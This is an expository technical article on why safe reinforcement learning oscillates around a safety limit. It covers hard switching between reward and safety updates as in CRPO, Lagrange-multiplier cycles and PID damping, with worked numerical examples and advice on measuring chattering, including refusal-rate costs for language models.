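# Oscillation at the safety limit when training switches between safety and performance

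## What is threshold-triggered switching, and what counts as oscillation?

Threshold-triggered switching is a way to train an AI system to perform well while keeping a measured harm below a limit. Before each adjustment to the system, the training program measures the harm. If the measurement is under the limit, the next adjustment improves performance. If it is over, the next adjustment reduces the harm and ignores performance. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error under safety requirements, took the method from constrained optimisation, and language model training uses related methods. A known weakness is that, near the limit, successive adjustments can undo one another and move the system's behaviour back and forth.

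### Policy, reward and safety cost

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. Training then makes many small changes, called updates, that raise the probability of actions that led to more reward.

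In a modern system, the policy is a neural network with a very large number of parameters. Each update moves them a short distance, set by the step size, along a gradient, the direction in which some objective rises fastest.

A safety cost is a second score, separate from the reward, that adds up whatever the designers want to keep low: collisions for a robot, say, or minutes with an overheated casing for the thermostat. Write J_0(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average, J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs on average, and d for the highest cost the designers will accept. The training problem is then:

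maximise J_0(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) states the problem in this form and allows several costs, each with its own limit. One cost is enough to show the oscillation. The constraint value g is J_c(π) − d, so a positive g means a violation.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy with nine zero-cost episodes and one with a cost of 250 satisfies a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) counts this average-cost version among the most popular and also lists stricter ones, in which the limit must hold in every episode or at every step. Most of the evidence on switching concerns the average-cost version, so a policy reported as within the limit can still have individual episodes that exceed it.

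### Three ways to train under a limit

The simplest approach is a fixed weighted sum. The designers choose a weight for the cost, subtract the weighted cost from the reward, and train on the result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this approach wherever the limit is non-negotiable, because the weight sets how much performance can make up for a loss of safety but doesn't fix the level of safety. A language model that should give no unsafe answers may learn to give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, and the combined score doesn't show that trade.

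They also give a case in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the point where sin(x) = ε. With any weight below 1 on sin(x), the weighted sum is smallest at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is smallest at x = 0, which gives up more performance than the limit requires. At a weight of exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, and the correct point between them still has a higher sum.

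The second approach makes the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier (λ), adjustable. After each measurement, the training program adds a small multiple of the constraint value to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. The weight on safety therefore grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks towards zero while it is under.

Hard switching drops the weight altogether. When the measured cost is at or below the threshold, the update follows the reward gradient alone; when the cost is above it, the update follows the direction that lowers the cost. (Xu and colleagues' CRPO algorithm works this way, with a small tolerance added to the limit.)

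A rescaling that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, apply to the multiplier puts all three schemes in one formula. Each update moves the policy along

(1 − u) × (reward gradient) − u × (cost gradient),

where u lies between 0 and 1. A fixed weighted sum holds u constant. A multiplier method sets u = λ/(1 + λ), which drifts as λ drifts. A hard switch allows only u = 0 and u = 1.

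Suppose the limit is 25, two successive measurements read 27 and then 24, and λ starts at 0.50 with an adjustment rate of 0.01. The multiplier goes to 0.52 and then to 0.51, so u falls only from 0.342 to 0.338. The hard switch goes from u = 1 to u = 0. The switch depends only on the latest measurement, whereas the multiplier is a running total of past violations and can keep the weight on safety high long after the measurements have come down. Xu and colleagues treat that delay as a defect of multiplier methods and the immediacy of the switch as an advantage. But with the switch, a tiny change in the measurement can also reverse the entire update.

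### The same problem for a language model

For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual set-up gives the complete reply one score, and that the reply does not determine the next prompt, so an "episode" is a single exchange. Safe RLHF, as described in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), uses two learned models to score helpfulness and harmfulness. Training maximises average helpfulness, subject to the constraint that average harmfulness stays at or below d.

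A cost that is easier to interpret is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. With a limit of 5% and 200 harmful test prompts, the model may answer at most ten. A model that refuses every request meets this limit with a cost of zero, so the performance measure has to include answering harmless requests.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How do I blow up a balloon?", and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process". *RISA* measures over-refusal as the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the model refuses. It also measures the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the safety cost used here is one minus that share.

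The two rates come from different prompts, but training tends to move them together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains that stronger safety training that raises refusals of harmful prompts can also raise refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them. Under hard switching, only performance updates contain a term that restrains over-refusal, so correction has to wait until the cost is back under the limit.

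The switch also depends on measuring refusal accurately. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports an automatic classifier that marked some models' replies to unsafe prompts as engagement when they pointed the user to support services and did not comply. A switch that relied on this classifier would count violations that had not happened and trigger more safety training. A yes-or-no count also hides gradual change. The judge prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that also rejects safe neighbouring requests. A model could move from grade 3 to grade 5 without any change in a binary refusal rate.

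### Four patterns that look alike

People describe several different behaviours as "oscillation at the limit". They have different causes and call for different remedies.

Chattering, a term from control engineering, is rapid alternation between performance and safety updates that moves the policy across the threshold and back every update or every few updates. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), a study of switching between controllers as limits become active, warns that noisy measurements can cause chattering and even chaotic behaviour. *Low-Bit Distributed Constrained Optimization with Application to Optimal Scheduling and Allocation* (2026) describes a closely related algorithm whose updates depend only on the signs of certain differences. A sign does not shrink as the algorithm nears the solution, so the algorithm never settles, and each step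 moves it by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

In a slow cycle, which takes many updates, the cost climbs past the limit, stays above it for a while, falls well below it and climbs again. Stooke and colleagues show this in multiplier training of a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, where the cost and the multiplier rise and fall a quarter-cycle apart.

A single large overshoot can follow a change of training data. Language-model developers train in stages and change the data between them. In the DeepSeek R1 recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts it, a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is followed by fine-tuning on roughly 800,000 examples, about a quarter of them general queries, and then by a mixed stage. A policy well within the limit on one mixture can be far outside it on the next. The nearest experimental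 parallel is in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), which changes where costs occur partway through an experiment and measures how often agents reach the goal safely. It cautions that the best achievable rate differs between layouts, so the rates before and after a change are not directly comparable. Likewise, unless a language model's test prompts stay the same across stages, an apparent jump in cost may come from the new prompts.

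Finally, a policy can hold steady at the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a damped multiplier method on two visual navigation tasks, each at two difficulty levels, with a cost limit of 50. The final costs were 49.79, 50.53, 50.30 and 50.38. These figures probably reflect boundary-hugging, but they can't establish that the policies were steady. Each is an average of end-of-training summaries from several runs, and a run that swung evenly between 40 and 60 could produce almost the same number.

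### What to plot

Four measurements distinguish the patterns: the cost of each run, the number of switches, the time in violation (the share of updates at which the cost exceeds the limit d) and the largest overshoot (the most by which the cost exceeds d). A multiplier method never switches outright, so the second measurement becomes the number of times its cost crosses the limit.

| Pattern | Cost curve of one run | Switches or crossings | Time in violation | Largest overshoot |
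|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattering | Sawtooth with a period of a few updates | A large share of all updates | Many very short spells | Usually about one update's movement |
| Slow cycles | Waves over tens or hundreds of updates | Few | Several long spells | Often many updates' worth of movement |
| Overshoot after a data change | One peak that starts at the change | One or two | One spell | Large, and does not recur |
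| Steady at the limit | Flat, apart from measurement noise | Depends on the noise | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | About the size of the noise |

Time in violation is the most commonly quoted of these and says little without the crossings. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot called Ant with a standard multiplier method and a limit of 25. The cost was over the limit at 38.7% of updates, which could easily pass for chattering. Yet it crossed the limit between only 5.2% of consecutive pairs of updates. If each update had landed above or below the limit independently of the one before, the crossing rate would have been about 47%. Half of all crossings are upward, so violations began about 2.6 times per hundred updates and lasted about 15 updates each. These are long excursions. (The logs cover all of training, so one long violation near the start may account for part of that average.)

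The size of violations should be measured separately. Yu and colleagues report an average overshoot of 3.25 on Ant, but that average includes the updates with no violation. Over the violating updates alone, it is roughly 8.4, a third of the limit. Stooke and colleagues add up violations over all of training, which is a sensible measure of total harm if harm accumulates evenly. But the sum is the same for one update at 100 over the limit as for a hundred updates at 1 over.

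Averaging across runs can hide oscillation completely, because two runs that cycle in opposite phase have a flat mean. Stooke and colleagues' plots of individual runs are therefore more informative here than the usual mean curve with a shaded band. It also matters whether a curve describes behaviour in training or in evaluation. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one method finished training with an average cost of 25.6 and a plain multiplier method with 43.0, against a limit of 25, but a 200-episode evaluation found no detectable difference in their rates of catastrophe. The policies sampled actions during training and acted deterministically in evaluation.

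The threshold that triggers a switch may differ from the safety limit, so switches should be counted at the threshold and violations at the limit. For example, with a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 2, the threshold is 27. A run that alternates between 26 and 28 switches at every update and violates the limit the whole time, but it never crosses 25, so counting limit crossings would miss every switch.

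Measurement noise can also be mistaken for oscillation. Suppose a language model answers exactly 5% of harmful requests, the limit is 5%, and each measurement uses a fresh sample of 200 harmful prompts. Even if the model never changes, about 42% of the measurements will exceed the limit, and the switch will change sides between nearly half of all consecutive measurements. Repeatedly measuring a single saved copy of the model provides a baseline. If those measurements cross the threshold as often as the training run did, noise from the limited sample size is enough to explain the switch count, which is then not evidence that the policy oscillated.

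## Why does a hard threshold drive a policy back and forth across the limit?

Under a hard switch, updates do not shrink as the policy approaches the limit. In ordinary gradient training, the slope flattens near the best policy, so a fixed step size produces smaller and smaller updates and the policy settles. The policy usually reaches a safety limit before then, while the reward is still rising steeply. The next performance update therefore pushes the policy over the limit, and the following safety update pushes it back.

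### The switching gradient rule

Let w stand for the policy's parameters, f(w) for its performance, g(w) for the constraint value, η for the step size and ε for the tolerance. Under hard switching, the next policy is

- w + η∇f(w) if g(w) ≤ ε,
- w − η∇g(w) if g(w) > ε,

where ∇ denotes the gradient.

*Subgradient methods with variants of Polyak step-size for quasi-convex optimization* (Puchinin, Stonyakin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by the mathematician Boris Polyak. *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023) also credits Polyak, and says such methods attract interest because each step needs little memory. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) instead credits Naum Shor and cites one of his books. Russian-language papers call the two kinds of update productive and non-productive steps.

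Upadhyay and colleagues also show that the rule closely resembles ordinary gradient training on a single score, performance minus a large multiple of the violation. This score has a sharp ridge at the threshold. The slope stays steep up to the ridge on both sides, so steps of fixed length keep crossing it.

### One iteration of CRPO

Xu and colleagues brought the rule to reinforcement learning in CRPO, which is short for constraint-rectified policy optimization. They started from an earlier switching method for convex problems with a single constraint, and extended it to the non-convex problems and multiple costs of safe reinforcement learning. Each iteration has four steps:

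1. Estimate, for the current policy, how much reward and how much of each cost will follow from taking a given action in a given situation.
2. Average those estimates over a batch of starting situations and actions, which gives one estimated total for each cost. This step needs no further interaction with the environment.
3. Compare each estimated total with its limit d plus the tolerance.
4. If every cost is within its threshold, make one update that raises the reward, and add the current policy to a list of candidates for the final output. If any cost is over, pick one such cost and make one update that lowers it.

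After each update, which can use any standard policy-training method, the program measures everything again. When several costs are over their thresholds, the algorithm may pick any of them to reduce, and lowering one can raise another. Training can therefore alternate between reducing two safety costs, as well as between improving safety and improving reward.

### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a policy has a single parameter w, its performance is simply w, and its constraint value is g = 3(w − 1). The limit then allows w to rise as far as 1. Let the step size be 0.1 and the tolerance zero. The gradient of the performance is 1, so a performance update adds 0.1 to w. The gradient of g is 3, so a safety update subtracts 0.3. A policy that starts at 0.95 repeats the same four values indefinitely:

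| w | g | Next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.15 | Performance: add 0.1 |
| 1.05 | +0.15 | Safety: subtract 0.3 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | Performance: add 0.1 |
| 0.85 | −0.45 | Performance: add 0.1 |

One in four updates is a safety update, and the same fraction of policies violates the limit. The average w is 0.90, below the best permitted value of 1.

The policy stays in the same region, so its upward and downward moves must cancel. If p is the share of safety updates, then (1 − p) × 0.1 = p × 0.3, so p = 1/4.

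The Lagrange multiplier also gives 1/4. Its correct value, λ*, is the weight on the safety cost at which the cost's pull cancels the reward's. Here 1 = 3λ*, so λ* = 1/3, and safety's share of the total weight is λ*/(1 + λ*) = 1/4. A multiplier method that settled at the solution would put a weight of 1/4 on safety in every update. The hard switch puts a weight of 1 on safety in one update out of four and 0 in the other three, which averages 1/4.

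Upadhyay and colleagues reach this ratio informally, by comparing the switch to a random draw that selects the safety gradient with probability λ*/(1 + λ*) and the performance gradient otherwise. They warn that this argument treats λ* as fixed, which is not correct in general. The comparison still explains why the policy keeps moving even when every measurement is exact. Each update at the solution is nonzero, even though the updates average to zero.

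The relation also works in reverse. *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* (2019) shows how to reconstruct approximate multipliers from a run of a switching method that does not store them. In the example, one safety update for every three performance updates implies a multiplier of 1/3.

A smaller step size shrinks the swing in proportion. At 0.01, the policy cycles through 0.995, 1.005, 0.975 and 0.985, so the swing falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and the average rises to 0.99. Each violation is smaller, but one in four policies still violates the limit. Smaller steps also slow training. A policy that starts at 0.05 first crosses the limit after 10 updates with the larger step size and after 96 with the smaller one.

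The average falls below the limit in this example because safety updates are larger than performance updates. If the constraint is g = (w − 1)/3 instead, a safety update subtracts only 0.033 from w, and λ* is 3. Three in four updates are then safety updates, three in four policies violate the limit, and the average w is above 1. A hard switch that works correctly can therefore still leave the policy slightly over the limit most of the time.

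A tolerance has a similar effect. With the original constraint and a tolerance of 0.3 on g, the cycle becomes 1.05, 1.15, 0.85 and 0.95. One update in four is still a safety update, but half the policies now violate the limit.

The formula λ*/(1 + λ*) gives the share of safety updates only when both updates use their raw gradients and the same step size. *humancompatible.train* (2025) describes constrained-training software that includes a switching method with separate step sizes for the objective and the constraint. If the safety step size in the original example is a third of the performance step size, both updates move w by 0.1. The policy then alternates between 0.95 and 1.05, and half of all updates are safety updates even though λ* is still 1/3. The formula also fails for training methods that control how far each update changes the policy. CRPO's own experiments used one of these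 methods, so λ* could not be inferred from their share of safety updates.

### Sliding along the limit

Control theory describes what happens to this back-and-forth motion as the steps become infinitely short. *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) considers a system that follows different laws of motion on either side of a surface. Where both laws push the system the same way across the surface, it passes through. Where both push it towards the surface, it cannot leave and moves along the surface, which is called sliding. Where both push it away, the standard analysis fails.

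In training, the surface consists of all the policies whose cost is exactly at the threshold. A small enough safety update always moves the policy toward the permitted side, so the policy crosses the surface where performance updates also lower the cost and slides along it where they raise the cost. Chattering persists only if performance and safety conflict at the threshold. If the best policy lies well inside the limit, training can settle there without switching.

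During ideal sliding, the system switches between the two laws infinitely fast. Aleksei Filippov replaced this switching with a mixture of the two directions, weighted so that only motion along the surface remains. Pedregal (2014), in *A Dynamical-System Perspective on Mathematical Programming*, applies this idea to the switching rule above with zero tolerance. He proves that, for smooth problems in which the gradient of g does not vanish near the limit, the stable resting points are the local solutions of the constrained problem. At a resting point on the limit, the weight on the safety direction is μ/(1 + μ), where μ is the multiplier, so the ratio that Upadhyay and colleagues derive informally is exact for infinitely short steps.

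We can see the sliding by adding a second parameter, v. Suppose performance is w − v²/2, the constraint on w is unchanged, and v starts at 1. The best permitted policy has w = 1 and v = 0. The parameter w goes through the same four-step cycle as before. Each performance update shrinks v by a tenth, and safety updates don't change it. After 40 updates, 30 of them for performance, v has fallen to about 0.04. The policy has moved along the limit almost to the best point, while w is still jumping back and forth across the limit.

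Progress along the limit takes a third longer than it would if every update contributed. With a multiplier of 9, only one update in ten would improve performance, and progress would take ten times as long. When staying safe means giving up a lot of performance, a hard switch uses most of its updates to return the policy to the limit.

Real systems only approximate ideal sliding. *Data-driven stabilization of switched and constrained linear systems* (2022) attributes this to time delays, hysteresis and controllers that act at intervals, but notes that the ideal closely approximates real behaviour when switching is fast. In *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control*, Kamal, Diana and colleagues (2026) enforce equality constraints by driving the multiplier with a switching signal. The system first moves to the constraint surface (the reaching phase) and then moves along it (the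 sliding phase). The size of its departure from ideal sliding, called chattering, is proportional to the time between updates and to the strength of the switching signal.

In their method, chattering moves the system only at right angles to the surface and does not disturb progress along it. The same is true in the two-parameter example because the slope in v does not depend on w. This is not guaranteed in a neural network, where the gradients change with the parameters, so a jump across the limit can also alter the direction of the next performance update.

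Switching between controllers need not cause chattering if there is no jump at the changeover. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* reports that well-designed industrial plants have switched smoothly between controllers for more than 60 years. In one of its cases, a barn fan runs at half speed unless a carbon dioxide controller calls for more. A selector takes the higher of the two speeds, which are equal at the moment of changeover, so the fan speed does not jump. In simulations of a fuller version of the barn, measurement delays of three minutes caused only minor oscillations. Under the gradient rule, by contrast, the two candidate updates push the cost in opposite directions at the changeover, and the jump between them causes the chattering.

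### Rotation when there are many parameters

A policy with more than one parameter has another possible source of oscillation. To study it, Upadhyay and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with an S-shaped curve, σ, which gradually raises the weight on safety from 0 to 1 as g passes the tolerance. As the curve's steepness, β, increases, it approaches a hard switch.

The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the update direction changes when the policy moves slightly. In ordinary gradient training, this matrix is symmetric and the path does not rotate. If the matrix has an antisymmetric part, the path can circle, as in a frictionless pendulum, whose position and speed cycle without settling.

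The Jacobian of the smoothed switch includes the slope of σ multiplied by the outer product of the two gradients, ∇f(∇g)ᵀ. This product is symmetric only if the two gradients lie along the same line, so in general the motion has a rotational part. The slope of σ is greatest at the threshold and increases with β, so the rotational part is stronger near the boundary and when the switch is sharper.

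Upadhyay and colleagues tested this on randomly generated convex quadratic functions of ten parameters, one to minimise and one as the constraint. From about the 20th update, as the run approached the permitted region, the values of both functions began to oscillate around their resting levels. A larger β produced larger oscillations, as the researchers had predicted.

However, overshoot alone predicts the same pattern. The one-parameter policy also oscillates, even though rotation is impossible with a single parameter. If the S-shaped curve replaces the hard switch in that example, the policy settles when β is below about 8.9 and keeps oscillating above that value.

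The rotational part also vanishes at the resting point of the smoothed dynamics, because the weighted gradients cancel there, which they can do only if they lie along the same line. Rotation can bend the path on the way to that point, but a persistent oscillation close to it must come from steps that are too long for such a steep switch. The test used the constant step size that converged fastest, which makes overshoot more likely. Repeating the test with much shorter steps and the same β would distinguish the two explanations, because shorter steps would reduce overshoot but not rotation.

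### False switches from noisy measurements

All the calculations so far assume that the training program uses the exact cost. *Some Primal-Dual Theory for Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2023) points out that switching methods can use noisy gradients, but they need an exact check of whether the policy meets the limit to choose which gradient to follow.

CRPO can only estimate each cost. Xu and colleagues' analysis therefore requires very accurate estimates. In the simplest setting, the number of estimation steps before each policy update has to grow roughly in proportion to the total number of policy updates, which is feasible in few practical training runs.

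An estimate that is too high can trigger a safety update for a policy that is within the limit, and one that is too low can allow a performance update for a policy that is already over it. Either error moves the policy in the wrong direction, and the update is full-sized no matter how close the estimate was to the threshold.

In the one-parameter example, suppose each measurement of g has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the amount by which one performance update changes g. In the long run, a quarter of all updates are still safety updates, because increases and decreases in g must cancel. But about 36% of those safety updates now happen while the policy is within the limit, and about a quarter of the updates made while it is over the limit are performance updates, which take it further over.

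Noise widens the swing. Without noise, w stays between 0.75 and 1.05. With noise, it is between 0.65 and 1.15 about 98% of the time, and its average falls from 0.90 to 0.88. But the share of policies in violation drops from 25% to 21%, so anyone who counted only violations would conclude that noise had made training safer.

Kamal and colleagues prove a related result for their own method. If the measurement error is bounded, the system stays within a band around the constraint surface but no longer converges to it. The width of the band depends on the size of the error and the strength of the switching signal.

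### What the CRPO experiments can show

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, argues that CRPO can alternate between reward and cost updates when a cost is near its threshold. Xu and colleagues' experiments are the obvious place to look for this alternation.

The experiments used two simulated tasks with two costs each. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps and earns 1 for each step. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it enters one of five strips of the track or the pole tilts by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, which runs for 500 steps per episode, a two-link arm earns 1 whenever its tip is at a set height. It incurs costs for applying torque in a particular direction while either link swings anticlockwise.

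Xu and colleagues compared CRPO, run with a tolerance of 0.5, with a primal-dual baseline that used the best multiplier step size they found for each task. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. CRPO's costs followed the limits almost exactly. The baseline also ended within the limits, but it took longer to bring its costs down and tended to enforce the limits too strictly or too loosely along the way.

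An average over ten runs at random phases of the same cycle fluctuates less than a single run, by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, so CRPO could still chatter in individual runs even if the average looks steady. In the noise-free one-parameter example, g has a standard deviation of 0.34 in a single run and only about 0.11 in the average of ten. A shaded band around the average does not show whether individual runs oscillate, since runs that hold steady at different levels can produce the same band as runs that all oscillate.

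Chattering may also be too small to see at the scale of the plots. Xu and colleagues repeated the Acrobot test with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and found almost identical learning curves. They took this as a sign that the tolerance needs little tuning. But if the switch holds the cost at the threshold, the cost should settle 9.5 higher with the largest tolerance than with the smallest. An episode of 500 steps can accumulate costs in the hundreds, so a difference of 9.5, or chattering of that size, may have been too small to notice.

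The curves describe the "output policy" at each stage. CRPO's formal output is a random pick from the candidate list, which contains only policies whose measured cost was within the threshold. If the curves follow that definition, they leave out the policies that triggered safety updates and therefore the peaks of any oscillation.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose separate measures for variation within a run and variation between runs. Within a run, they compute the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of the changes from each evaluation to the next. Before comparing runs, they filter out rapid fluctuations. This separation is much better suited to finding chattering in the safety cost of individual runs than an averaged curve is.

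Chan and colleagues' main measure of variation within a run, the interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, can miss a hard switch. If fewer than a quarter of the updates in a noise-free run are safety updates, and the performance updates all change the cost by the same amount, the middle half of the changes are identical. The interquartile range is then zero, however far the cost drops at each safety update. They also propose a measure of the most extreme changes, which would register those drops if applied to falls in cost.

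Evaluation frequency matters too. Chan and colleagues note that most of their measures do not depend systematically on it, provided that performance has no cyclical pattern. But chattering can be cyclical. In the one-parameter example, an evaluation after every fourth update would record the same value each time, so the curve would be flat at 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 or 1.05, depending on when the first evaluation took place.

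## Is the oscillation of Lagrange-multiplier training the same problem?

Multiplier training also pushes a policy back and forth across the limit, but the cause is the multiplier's delayed response rather than the full-sized updates at the threshold that make a hard switch overshoot. The result is usually a slow cycle instead of chattering.

### A running total of violations

In symbols, the plain multiplier update is

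λ ← max(0, λ + αg),

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Unless λ hits zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the sum of every g so far. Engineers call a controller that acts on an accumulated error an integral controller. A heater under integral control would set its power by adding up all the past gaps between the target and the room's temperature. After a long cold spell the total is large, so the heater keeps running hard when the room reaches the target, and the room gets too hot.

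The same thing happens to λ. It rises as long as the policy is over the limit, so it peaks when the policy gets back to the limit and extra safety is no longer needed. It then falls only while the policy is under the limit. This explains why the cost and the multiplier were a quarter-cycle apart in Stooke and colleagues' robot runs.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes two ways that updating the multiplier λ can go wrong. If λ rises too little, training ignores the constraint. If λ rises too far, or falls too slowly afterwards, training enforces the constraint more strictly than necessary and loses performance. When training oscillates, it alternates between these two failures.

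### The equation of the cycle

The one-parameter policy from the previous section shows the cycle exactly. Its performance is w, its constraint value is g = 3(w − 1), and the correct multiplier is 1/3. Treat training as continuous, and let one unit of time be ten updates at a step size of 0.1. Then

- w′ = 1 − 3λ
- λ′ = 3α(w − 1),

where a prime means a rate of change. The first line is the pull of the reward minus λ times the pull of safety. Differentiating it and substituting the second line gives

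w″ = −3λ′ = −9α(w − 1).

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring whose rest position is w = 1. The weight oscillates with a period of 2π/(3√α), which is about 21 time units, or 210 updates, when α is 0.01. The equation has no damping term, so the oscillation never dies out.

Suppose the policy reaches the limit from below with λ at zero. One cycle then looks like this:

| Time since reaching the limit | w | λ | Situation |
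|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | At the limit, with the cost rising at full speed |
| 5.2 | 4.33 | 0.33 | Largest violation; λ has only now reached its correct value |
| 10.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Back at the limit, with λ at twice its correct value |
| 15.7 | −2.33 | 0.33 | Furthest below the limit |
| 20.9 | 1.00 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

The largest overshoot in w is 1/(3√α), so raising α a hundredfold makes the swings ten times smaller and ten times faster. The floor at λ = 0 prevents larger steady swings, because they would need a negative multiplier. A policy that starts far below the limit climbs to it with λ at zero and enters the cycle at the first row.

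Stooke and colleagues take the general version of this equation from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. With many parameters, written as a vector **x**, it is

**x**″ + A**x**′ + αg∇g = 0.

The matrix A consists of the second derivatives of the training loss plus λ times those of the constraint. It measures curvature and acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction, the system converges to a solution that meets the constraint, although it may oscillate on the way.

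In the one-parameter example both functions are straight lines, so A is zero and nothing damps the oscillation. If performance were w − 0.3(w − 1)² instead, the reward would level off as w rose, and the policy would settle without oscillating. Settling isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because the curvature changes during training and can be negative in some directions.

The order of the updates also affects the oscillation. If the program computes the new w and the new λ from the same old values, the swings in the example grow by about 10% per cycle until the floor at λ = 0 stops the growth. If it updates λ first and then uses the new λ to update w, the swings stay bounded. Sohrabi and colleagues use this alternating order, partly for that reason.

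### A proportional term as friction

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, which turned it into a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, one of the most widely used designs in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost).

K_I corresponds to α, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain method. The proportional term, K_P, makes λ respond to the present violation as well as to past ones.

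In the example, the proportional term adds K_P g′ to λ′. Since g′ = 3w′, the equation becomes

w″ = −9α(w − 1) − 9K_P w′.

The last term opposes the motion in proportion to its speed, as friction does. The policy settles as fast as it can without oscillating when 9K_P is twice 3√α, a condition called critical damping. For α = 0.01, this gives K_P ≈ 0.067.

At that setting, the largest overshoot in w drops from 3.33 to 1.23, and there is no second swing. But w then approaches 1 from above, so every policy after the first crossing is slightly over the limit. The multiplier has to end at 1/3, and the proportional term contributes nothing at the limit, so the running total must supply all of it. This requires a net violation of λ*/α, whatever the value of K_P. A larger K_P only spreads that violation over a longer time. With K_P = 0.2, the largest overshoot is 0.51, but 21 time units after the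 crossing the policy is still 0.20 over the limit, compared with 0.04 at critical damping. A larger α would reduce the total violation.

With many parameters, the friction acts only on movements that change the safety cost. Oscillation in other directions has to die out by itself.

Adding a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², to the training loss has almost the same effect. In the example, the effect is identical, with c in place of K_P. But when the constraint is curved, the penalty adds a second term that may weaken the damping. Stooke and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method lacks this term.

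The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even if the policy is still under the limit. In the example, K_D = 0.1 alone nearly halves the speed at which the policy approaches the limit and cuts the overshoot from 3.33 to 2.42, but it does not damp the cycle, which continues. The term also works only in a narrow range of K_D, because training can react only to the last measured rise. Above K_D = 1/9, the correction is larger than the rise that caused it, and the weight on safety jumps between zero and a high value on alternate updates, much like a hard switch.

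### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested these ideas in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots cross an arena to a series of goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. With a plain multiplier, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments.

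Raising K_I shortened and shrank the waves, as the spring equation predicts, until they disappeared. But the largest values also reduced the reward on a Doggo navigation task with a cost limit of 50. Results from another Doggo task suggest why. At K_I = 0.1, the weight on safety jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, and the robot could learn from the reward at every update. A very responsive integral controller therefore has some of the faults of a hard switch.

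With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillation on the navigation task fell to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed high for any K_I below 0.1. The researchers also compared the total violation over training in four environments, averaging four runs at each setting. In all four, the proportional term reduced the total violation when K_I was below 0.1, but above that the fast integral term dominated. On the navigation task, adding the proportional term also produced combinations of high reward and low total violation that no setting of the plain multiplier achieved.

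The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a Doggo button-pressing task. In a separate test, the researchers raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, and the derivative term made the cost rise to the new limit more gradually.

These controllers processed their measurements before acting on them. The proportional term used a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each update, and the derivative term compared costs 15 updates apart. The researchers tuned the gains by hand.

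### Does damping help elsewhere?

Sohrabi and colleagues found a clear benefit outside reinforcement learning. Their controller, νPI, has a proportional and an integral term, with optional smoothing (ν) of the proportional one. They trained an image classifier in which each of several layers could keep at most 30% of its parameters. With a plain multiplier, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With νPI, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and accuracy was 86.2%. Raising the proportional gain, K_P, steadily reduced the overshoot below the limit, but at high values the model stopped before reaching the limit and remained in violation, much like the one-parameter policy with too much damping.

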